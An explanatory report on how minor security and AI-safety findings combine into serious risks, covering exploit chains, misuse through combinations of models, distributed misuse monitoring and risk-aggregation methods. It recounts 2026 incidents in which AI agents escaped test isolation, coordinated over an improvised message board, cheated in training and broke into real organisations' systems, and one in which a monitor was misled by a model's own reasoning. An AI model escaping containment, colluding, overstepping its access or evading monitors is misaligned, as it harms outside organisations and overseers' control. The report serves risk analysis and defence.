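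When flaws become easier to chain, an old list of findings can become more dangerous while every rating on it stays the same. A flaw's CVSS base score doesn't include the effort of finding a second flaw to combine it with. Some teams could safely ignore minor flaws because few attackers could put in that effort. That reason is weaker if a small group of attackers can do in a week what used to take most of a year.

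### Whether minor flaws alone were enough

| Chain | Ratings of its parts | Were all the parts minor? |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti, 2024 | One Critical, three High (one of these Medium by another score) | No |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2024 | One Critical, one Medium | No |
| Juniper, 2023 | Four Medium | By their ratings at the time, but one flaw later proved Critical |
| Cloudflare's tests, 2026 | "Low-severity", with no published scores | Reported, but outsiders can't check |
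| XBOW's Chrome chain, 2026 | Two High, one with no confirmed public identifier | No |
| Anthropic's Chrome chain, 2026 | Four flaws, probably all Critical or High | Probably not |

The last row is an inference. Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws, all rated Critical or High, that Google had fixed by the version that blocked the chain. The four flaws in the chain were probably among them.

The Palo Alto case supports the weaker claim that a minor flaw can make a serious one worse. The Ivanti case and the two Chrome chains mainly show serious flaws used together. No case in the table has published ratings that were all minor and stayed minor.

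There is no clean public example of a chain in which every link is minor, partly because a flaw that lets a stranger in over the network and does a lot of damage will score High or Critical. For every link to be minor, the way in must have only a small direct effect. Such chains may exist but get little attention, because journalists and agencies mostly cover attacks on widely used products, and a company that finds a chain of minor bugs in its own code can fix them quietly. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that these chains are rare. Still, the Ivanti and Palo Alto attacks do not prove the strong claim.

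If the ratings had existed in time, a team that promptly fixed every flaw rated High or Critical would have broken most of these chains. The exception is the Juniper chain, where a team working from the separate ratings would have fixed none of the flaws.

### How few flaws attackers use

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which is a good reason not to treat every minor finding as part of a possible disaster. At that rate, attackers would exploit 14 flaws in a list of 1,000. If a reviewer marked 100 of the 1,000 as possible links in a chain, at least 86 would be false alarms, and each would take time away from other work.

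Serious chains are possible even when the share is low, because attackers need only a few flaws that fit together. The 1.4% includes flaws used in chains, and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities contains all four of the Ivanti flaws. The share also covers only known exploitation, which may be much less than what attackers could do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes a test in which Mythos Preview picked 40 potentially exploitable flaws from 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel and built working attacks for more than half of the 40. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Linux flaws are not a random sample of all software flaws, but they suggest that attackers leave many usable flaws unexploited.

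So far, the AI-built chains described here are laboratory results. XBOW reports that nobody used its three flaws against Chrome users, and Anthropic's exploits were demonstrations. These results show that chaining has become cheaper, which could lead to more attacks, but they are not evidence that attacks have already increased.

False findings are a problem even when each finding is considered alone. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs report them whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words such as "possibly" vastly outnumber solid ones. Its own system deliberately over-reports so that it misses fewer bugs. This suits an early search, but Cloudflare calls the same tendency "ruinous" for the people who must decide what to fix.

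Looking for chains could make this worse, because a model can describe almost any two bugs as a possible combination. Cloudflare responds by demanding more proof. A second AI agent tries to disprove each finding but can't add its own, and Mythos Preview can often supply a small program that demonstrates the problem. A working demonstration of a chain shows reviewers that its parts fit together.

### Why reachability matters more than the count

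A flaw is *reachable* if input that an attacker controls can get to it from outside the system. Cloudflare considers the reachability check the most important of the eight stages in its process. When its system confirms a bug in a shared library (code that many programs use), a separate AI agent checks each program that uses the library to see whether an attacker could reach the bug there. Cloudflare also found that models reason better when they are asked separately whether the code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach the fault.

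The number of findings does not show how far an attacker could get, and it can make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Ten reports may describe the same mistake in the code, which is why Cloudflare merges findings with a shared root cause. A single bug in a library may be harmless in most of the programs that use it, or may expose dozens of them.

Each flaw in a chain can be seen as a step from one level of access to another. In the Palo Alto case, one flaw took an outsider to administrator access and the other took an administrator to root control. Version 5.0 of the Ivanti appliance had two known flaws that required administrator access, but none of the four that let an outsider gain it. Ten more flaws that only an administrator could use would have raised the count of flaws by ten but made little difference to an outsider. One new flaw that gave outsiders administrator access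 would have raised the count by only one, but it could have let them use all the administrator-only flaws at once.

Whether an attacker can reach a flaw depends on where they start. The Palo Alto flaw rated Medium is useless to a stranger by itself, but a dishonest administrator can use it immediately. Anthropic's Android chain requires physical access to the phone, which rules out most attackers but not a thief. An assessor has to decide which attackers to consider before calling a flaw unreachable.

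A flaw's rating also depends on how the owner sets up the system. If only a few trusted internal machines can connect to the firewall's management page, Palo Alto Networks lowers the score of the Critical flaw from 9.3 to 5.9 and that of the other flaw from 6.9 to 5.9, so both parts of the chain are Medium. The lower scores are reasonable because an attacker would first have to control one of the trusted machines. But they would no longer hold if a separate flaw in one of those machines gave an attacker that control, or if an employee removed the restriction while fixing an unrelated connection problem.

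Cloudflare therefore recommends designing systems so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to another. This also protects against chains that nobody has found, because it removes steps that many combinations would need. It takes engineering time, but the team doesn't have to predict which minor flaws could be combined.

The same question applies to findings about AI systems. In the office assistant example, the danger depended on whether outsiders could add documents. Checking is harder than for most software, where a tester can often trace whether input reaches a particular line of code. A model may follow a hidden instruction in one attempt out of fifty, so testers have to estimate how often that step works and how many attempts an attacker would get.

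## When acceptable AI outputs and small test failures combine

A software flaw stays in the code until someone fixes it, so testers can return to it and check what it connects to. But much of AI evaluation tests behaviour, and the records cover only what evaluators chose to observe, usually a single reply, conversation, agent run or model. If harm comes from a combination larger than the thing tested, every test can pass. For example, a reviewer who grades a chatbot's replies separately can't tell whether it has agreed with every complaint from the same user for a month.

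Such a case is evidence of poor aggregation only if someone had already recorded the parts as minor findings. If nobody had, a better rule for combining findings would not have helped, because the findings were missing.

### Models that are safe alone

Developers usually test one model at a time for misuse. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether someone could get harmful results by combining models that were each safe alone. The strong models in their main test, from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, nearly always refused harmful requests. Most of the weaker models, which anyone can download, nearly always answered but often lacked the skill to complete the task. The two kinds of model were therefore safe for different reasons, and someone could combine them to get harmful results without breaking the strong model's safeguards.

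The researchers set 300 tasks, each to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, succeeded at none of them on its own.

| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The result is clearest for Llama 2 70B. It and the model it was paired with almost never succeeded alone, but together they succeeded in 43% of the tasks. In a control test, one model did all the stages of the work and gained little, so the improvement came from combining models. The results in the other rows are less clear. Mistral and Mixtral already succeeded alone in about a quarter of the tasks, so they were hardly safe to begin with, and Mixtral gained only six percentage points.

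GPT-4 graded the programs and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, so the percentages are approximate. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. The models are now several generations old, and the numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

In this experiment, the strong model's developer would have had no finding to record, because the model refused the harmful requests and its other answers were acceptable. The weaker model's developer might have recorded a willingness to answer harmful requests and rated it minor because the answers rarely worked. That rating depends on the model's lack of skill, which another company's model can make up for. Neither developer would have a record of both the strong model's skill and the weaker model's willingness, so this is mainly a case of missing findings. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations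 for as long as a model is in use, since any new model from another company can change the risk.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also advises developers to evaluate how capabilities interact and how models interact. Its definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm from a chain of related events or from several failures at once. But *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on attacks against individual models and do not mention protection against harmful combinations of models.

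### Misuse spread over many conversations

A person can also spread misuse over many requests to one service. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides test tasks for this problem. Weak models can't do the tasks and safe strong models refuse them, so researchers can measure how much help a person still gets from the models available. The proposed defence keeps a record of each user's past requests and blocks the user if the record as a whole suggests misuse. It works only if the provider can recognise a returning user.

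*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) measures how much context from related conversations helps. A standard monitor, which judged each conversation alone, caught 75% of misuse campaigns (groups of conversations that serve one harmful aim), so most campaigns contained at least one conversation that looked suspicious by itself. A monitor that also looked at related earlier conversations caught 81% to 87%, and caught them sooner.

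These figures are somewhat generous, because a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused even one harmful request. The monitor with the wider view refused between 2.35% and 3.09% of harmless conversations, about the same as the standard monitor. At those rates, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would mistakenly refuse roughly 24,000 to 31,000 of them. A provider can run such a monitor only on records it holds, so the monitor may miss what the same person does with another company's model.

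### Harm that builds up without an attacker

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a kind of harm that needs no attacker. In its hypothetical example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same account, and the person may find it harder to consider any other.

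Li and colleagues use *accumulative AI risk* for risk that develops as interactions repeat, persist, follow a certain order or feed back into each other. Their example differs from a rare failure that recurs across independent uses because each exchange can change the next one, so nobody can calculate the total risk from the failure rate of single replies. A later reply can also correct an earlier one.

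The proposed mechanism is a loop borrowed from social media, in which a service observes what a person does, infers something about them, adapts what it shows them and so influences what they do next. Each step has some support in social media research. One study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another found that social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others and no change in the rest, so an average can hide the people who are harmed.

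Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could tighten this loop. A chatbot writes new text for each user, while a social media feed mostly selects from existing posts. It can interpret what users say about their fears and relationships, and some chatbots remember this in later sessions. People also use the same assistant for work, shopping and personal problems, so information from one area can shape advice in another. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and nobody has yet compared the effect with that of social media.

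The case study combines three problems: sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), loss of privacy, and manipulation. An agreeable assistant encourages a user to return and disclose more. These disclosures form a detailed profile, which the system could use to steer the user towards a hidden aim.

| Part of the loop | Evidence that Li and colleagues cite | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
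| Sycophancy | Training on people's preferences can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. Three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world contact | Whether this holds for other people and other styles of reply |
| Loss of privacy | Language models can infer private facts about people from ordinary text | Whether a particular assistant keeps and uses such a profile |
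| Manipulation | A personalised version of GPT-4 was highly persuasive in debates compared with human opponents | How much of the effect came from personalisation |
| The whole loop | None | Whether it occurs |

There is evidence for the separate parts of the loop, but the case for the complete loop rests on an analogy. Some results also count against it. In a four-week randomised study, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

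If the loop does occur, a reviewer who judged each reply separately would pass most of them, so again there would be no minor findings to add up. Evaluators would have to follow an assistant's behaviour over many sessions. Tests with simulated users could show whether it keeps up a risky pattern, but only studies of real people can show whether anyone is worse off. Such studies are slow, and monitoring for these patterns requires access to very private conversations. Li and colleagues would therefore demand more evidence for a long-term personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

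### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

Two companies disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during safety tests. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its customer safeguards so it could measure their full abilities.

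The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Scoring one agent in isolation would therefore have understated what the group could do.

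OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several weaknesses that contributed to its models' breach of Hugging Face. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During training, the main model involved had also cheated in increasingly complex ways, which the training then rewarded. OpenAI had programs that monitor agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

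The agents also acted on the mistaken assumption that even correct answers would be worthless unless the agents could fool a check on how they had obtained them. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they got them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

An unsolvable task normally wastes some computing time, and an agent that cheats normally spoils a test result. These are minor problems as long as the agent can't reach anything outside the test. Here, the agents broke the test's isolation by combining previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

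Staff had noticed parts of the problem earlier, as the technical report from OpenAI shows.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know of the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
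| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | They took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the test and, a day later, connected it to the attack on Hugging Face |

This case comes closest in this section to a failure of aggregation. Different staff had seen the message board in May and June, yet the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it. The advice to let the June test continue suggests that responders considered the activity tolerable, although OpenAI has published no severity rating for it. Nobody had recorded the flaws that let the agents out in July, so staff could not have predicted the exact route. But they already had a reason to stop, because agents had communicated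 without permission and reached the internet.

Only OpenAI's own account covers this part, because METR's investigation left out both the earlier incidents during training and the company's own investigation. OpenAI warns that agents can find attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". It also admits that it escalated early warnings poorly. That is a separate problem, but a reviewer can assess weaknesses together only after hearing about all of them.

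OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its newest models and requiring that written reasoning be monitored in tests of its more capable ones. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a test. In June, the test had continued while staff investigated, but for the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

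### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

Four of the runs hit the same organisation, where Claude obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. In the last, a model broke into a company's application and later stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

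Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had assumed that the test environments were cut off from the internet, and the instructions told Claude they were. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could search, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Without internet access, none of this would have harmed outsiders. But the environments were connected, and in its written reasoning Claude often treated real systems as part of the exercise. As with the office assistant, each weakness looked harmless because of a condition that another weakness removed.

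The open connection was the most important part of the combination, but nobody had recorded it as even a minor finding because neither company knew about it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the environment itself. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

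In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it revised this explanation and identified two problems in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

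Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, though not necessarily before every incident. For example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical. Combining these findings could not have revealed the open connection, but they could have prompted someone to ask what a reckless model would do if the isolation failed. However, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. The mild cases were also a poor guide to severity, since Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

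The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, with internet access left open by mistake. Listing the incidents separately could hide this shared cause.

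Anthropic's follow-up tests revealed another shared cause. One of its monitoring systems, which uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident. The monitor treated the environment as simulated because Mythos 5's reasoning described it that way. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Counting the model's own judgment and this monitor as two independent safeguards would therefore have overestimated the protection.

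Some earlier warnings do resemble minor findings that people wrongly set aside. Automated checks had flagged faults in some of Anthropic's training environments, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating, and human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and that model attacked simulated companies to a degree that the ordinary models did not. This makes the explanation plausible, but the later investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

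## What different rules for combining risks preserve and lose

Once a team has rated its findings, it needs a rule for combining the ratings into one result. The simplest rules use only the ratings. Others also use how likely each failure is, what conditions it requires, and which failures tend to happen together. These rules preserve more information about how findings interact, but AI developers often don't have the inputs they need.

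Suppose testers record ten findings in each of two AI systems and give every finding a score of 3 out of 10. The findings in System A are unrelated, but three of those in System B form a chain that lets an outsider take private files, as in the office assistant example. Any rule that uses only the scores gives both systems the same result.

| Rule | System A | System B | System B once testers record the chain |
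|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Number of findings | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Number scoring 7 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 30 | 30 | 39 |
| Maximum score | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In the last column, testers have found the chain and recorded it as an eleventh finding with a score of 9. The maximum triples, but the average barely changes. The rules differ in how visible the chain remains after someone has found it, but none of them can reveal it in the first place.

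### Averages and counts

An average uses every score but discards how the scores are spread. Ten scores of 3 have the same average as three scores of 10 and seven of 0. An average can also fall when nothing has improved. If testers add ten trivial findings with a score of 1 to System A's list, its average drops from 3 to 2. A system whose testers record every problem can therefore look safer than one whose testers record only the worst.

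*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares a summary score to a course grade and warns that, in the worst case, a summary hides critical information. Averaging makes sense for coursework, where a good essay can make up for a bad test, but a good privacy result doesn't stop an attack through an email tool.

Counting findings ignores how severe each one is. Duplicate reports raise the count, and a chain of findings that took a month to discover adds only one to it. Counting only the findings above a severity cut-off solves part of this problem, but it removes every minor finding before anyone considers how they fit together.

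Some rules involve averaging despite their names. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that scores the safety of AI models and offers a "worst-case" option. With this option, the software takes each test item's lowest score across several conditions, then averages those scores over a group of items. In a group of ten items, if nine never score below 100 and one falls to 0, the group still scores 90.

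### The maximum

Taking the maximum prevents a bad result from disappearing among good ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for that reason. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, engineers trace how an accident could happen and estimate its likelihood and severity. In the AI version, assessors write scenarios and assign each one a severity band and a likelihood band. A table called a risk matrix converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. A workbook then reports the highest level for each group of system characteristics and overall.

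Taking the maximum discards the number of risks, so one scenario at level 6 gives the same result as fifty. This matters when the risks can occur separately. The top likelihood band in the workbook covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, so a risk with a 1% chance falls below it. But the chance that at least one of twenty such risks occurs, if they are independent, is 18.2%, which falls in the top band. The workbook partly makes up for this with a second output that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

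It also has an optional step for interactions. Assessors go through pairs of characteristics, such as a capability and a type of access, and consider whether the two together create a risk that neither creates alone. If so, they record a new scenario with its own severity and likelihood, which the maximum can then include, much like adding the eleventh finding to System B. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to go through. The step also pairs broad characteristics rather than test findings, so finding a chain like the one in the office assistant would still depend on an assessor suspecting it.

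### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, assessors multiply each score by a weight that reflects its importance, then add the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each *x* is a score and each *w* is its weight. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) uses the example of a chatbot whose owners might give reliability and bias high weights and transparency a low one, because they consider harmful answers worse than unexplained ones. Suppose the risk scores are 6 for reliability, 4 for bias and 8 for transparency. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is 3 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 5.4, and transparency contributes the least even though it has the worst score.

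That may be what the owners intend, but a reader who sees only 5.4 can't tell. The comparison covers twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. The numerical rules in them take the maximum, take the average, or add some scores and subtract others. None adjusts its weights to suit the application. A weighted sum that did would be more flexible, but someone would have to justify the weights.

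*AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the actions of AI agents, combines a weighted sum with a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread. This recovers some of the information an average loses, because it distinguishes three scores of 10 and seven of 0 from ten scores of 3. It wouldn't distinguish System A from System B, though, because the ten scores within each system are all the same.

A sum's main weakness is that each finding adds the same amount regardless of the other findings. The office assistant's sending of files without confirmation would add the same amount whether or not the assistant could also follow instructions contained in documents. An analyst could add a term for that combination, but only after learning that it matters.

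Multiplication allows one number to change the effect of another. The dashboard software can combine a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c*, both out of 100:

score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ

The user chooses *w*, the weight on capability. With *w* at 0.5 and a safety score of 90, a model with a capability of 20 scores 84.9 and one with a capability of 65 scores 56.1. A more capable model therefore scores lower for the same safety result. This is a sensible general adjustment, but it contains no information about any particular route to harm.

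### From scores to probabilities

Severity scores are mostly positions on a scale, so multiplying two of them has no clear meaning. Probabilities follow known rules. The earlier formula for one failure repeated over many uses extends to *n* independent risks of different sizes:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If twenty risks of 1% each are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. Adding the risks gives 20%, which is too high because it counts overlaps more than once. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 1%, if all twenty events always happen together, to 20%, if no two ever do.

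The chance that several independent events all occur is the product of their probabilities. Three events with a 10% chance each have a 0.1% chance of all occurring. For a chain, the calculation has to use conditional probabilities:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A has occurred) × P(C if A and B have occurred)

Suppose each of three steps succeeds 10% of the time in separate tests. Multiplying those results gives the full chain a 0.1% chance of success. But if success at the first step raises the chance of the second to 90%, and success at both raises the chance of the third to 90%, the chain succeeds 8.1% of the time, which is 81 times as often.

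### When safeguards share a weakness

Dependence matters just as much when safeguards share a cause of failure. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful requests have a feature, such as an unusual language, that defeats all three. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.16% of the other requests. The chance that all three miss a request is:

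0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ = 0.0205, or about 2.05%

That is about twenty times the independent figure, even though testing each safeguard separately gives 10% in both cases. The shared cause also changes which repairs are worthwhile.

| Safeguards | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.10% |
| Three, with a 2% shared cause | 2.05% |
| The same three, with half as many failures from other causes | 2.01% |
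| The same three and a fourth with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| The original three, with the shared cause reduced to 1% | 1.05% |

Adding a fourth safeguard here barely reduces the risk, while halving the probability of the shared cause nearly halves it. A team that knew only the safeguards' separate failure rates could not predict this.

Testers can look for a shared cause of failure by sending the same requests through all the safeguards and counting how often all of them fail on the same request. In 1,000 harmful requests, they would expect about one complete failure if the safeguards were independent and about twenty with the shared cause. This works only if the test includes requests with the feature that triggers the shared failure. A test entirely in English would miss a weakness that appears only in another language, however many requests it used.

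### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause one unwanted outcome, called the top event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the method as tracing this event back to its root causes. Analysts also use event trees, which start from a first failure and trace how later safeguards could succeed or fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

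Fault trees mainly use two kinds of connection, AND gates and OR gates. An AND gate requires every event below it to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. For the office assistant, the top event is an outsider obtaining the company's files. An AND gate connects it to the three findings: A (obeying instructions in documents), B (a shared folder open to outsiders) and C (sending files without confirmation).

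Suppose testers then find that outsiders can also email documents to the assistant (D). An attacker needs only one of B and D, so the tree becomes A AND (B OR D) AND C.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that causes the top event and has no unnecessary members. This tree has two, {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}. Closing the shared folder was a complete repair when B was the only way in, but now it leaves the second set intact. Fixing either A or C breaks both sets, so the best repair has changed even though the ratings of A, B and C haven't. A minimal cut set with only one member would be even more urgent, because that failure could cause the harm by itself.

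With probabilities, analysts can also calculate the chance of the top event. Suppose that A works in 20% of attempts, each of the two ways in is open 50% of the time, independently of the other, and C always works. The chance of success is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 15%. An analyst who treated the two routes as independent would give each a 10% chance and calculate 19%, which is too high because both routes fail whenever A fails.

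Ignoring a shared factor leads an analyst to overestimate the chance that an attack with several alternative routes will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that safeguards will all fail. The analyst can't correct for dependence just by adding a safety margin, without knowing which case applies.

A fault tree contains only the failures that the people who built it thought of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes fault trees as clear and easy to calculate, but says they handle feedback, shared causes and uncertain estimates less well. Feedback is a particular problem when modeling AI agents, because they can try one route, learn from the failure and choose another.

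### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows what an attacker could reach in a system and how. Each point is a state, such as "outsider" or "administrator", and each arrow is a weakness that lets an attacker move from one state to another. The two Palo Alto Networks flaws, for example, would be two arrows in a row. Murray and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Sheyner and colleagues as a source for the method.

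The main advantage is that analysts can record what each weakness requires and provides, and software can then search for connections, so the analysts don't have to think of the whole chain. In System B, the software could find the route through the three findings even if different people had recorded them, but only if they described the conditions in matching terms. If one tester wrote "shared folder" and another wrote "document store" for the same thing, the software might not connect the two.

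Murray and colleagues point out that attack graphs become unwieldy for large systems and often depend on strong assumptions of independence. AI systems add another problem because their weaknesses may work only some of the time. If a step works in one attempt out of fifty, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 86.7% chance of at least one success. A graph that shows only whether a step is possible would show this step the same way as one that works every time, and a graph that omits it as unreliable would miss a likely route.

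### The number of combinations

A team without this kind of record could try to check every combination by hand. A list of 100 findings contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about ten weeks of full-time work, and the groups of three would take more than six years. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies the number of groups of three by about eight.

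If reviewers mistakenly flagged 1% of the groups of three, they would also have more than 1,600 false chains to investigate. Recording preconditions reduces this work because reviewers can skip groups of unrelated weaknesses, but weaknesses that look unrelated may still be connected through a condition nobody recorded.

Risk models have a similar problem because their inputs may be correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs form forty-five. Most current AI risk models avoid estimating these correlations by treating the inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But estimating every correlation would require still more uncertain numbers, which could make the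 result worse. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep risk models small.

### Sequences of events in AI risk models

Murray and colleagues build their models around a sequence of events that leads to harm. For cyberattacks, the expected yearly damage is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, so small improvements can combine into a large one. Suppose fifty groups each make four attempts a year, an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, and a successful attack causes $2 million of damage. The chance of success is 3.1%, and the expected damage is $12.5 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time and the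 expected damage rises to $31.1 million a year. A tester who examined any one step could reasonably call the change modest, but together the five changes multiply the expected damage by about 2.5.

The method also preserves uncertainty. Experts give a best guess and a range for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range of possible totals. If several steps depend on the same factor, such as an attacker's skill, analysts can link them all to it. The computer uses only one expert's estimates in each run, so it doesn't mix one person's optimistic view of a step with another's pessimistic view of the next.

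Murray and colleagues don't measure how the number of attackers and the chance of success vary together, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 50 attackers and a 3% success rate and the other with 150 attackers and a 9% success rate. If each attacker makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 7.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 6.

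The method also leaves out routes that nobody has modelled. Analysts often cover these with a leak term, a small probability for unknown causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't included every path. Their scenarios favour attacks with historical precedents. They also warn that their ranges reflect uncertainty about average outcomes, so the method probably understates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. These omissions are serious for a team worried about an unfamiliar combination of minor findings.

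Breaking a sequence into more steps can show which step is the main obstacle, and therefore the best place for a safeguard, but it doesn't necessarily make the overall estimate more accurate. Experts may imagine different methods when they estimate separate steps, and the product of their estimates may then describe an attack that no one would carry out. A single estimate of the whole stage can be more accurate, though it explains less.

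### What researchers have validated

The formulas are mathematically sound. What remains uncertain is whether analysts have included the right events, connections and probabilities.

Murray and colleagues tested part of this by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates to review, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and showed only that the expert could recognise some wrong numbers, not that the other nine were right.

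They also tested whether language models could replace some of the human experts, since a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with rare skills. The language models' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two different tests of similar skills differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. The two could therefore fail for the same reason.

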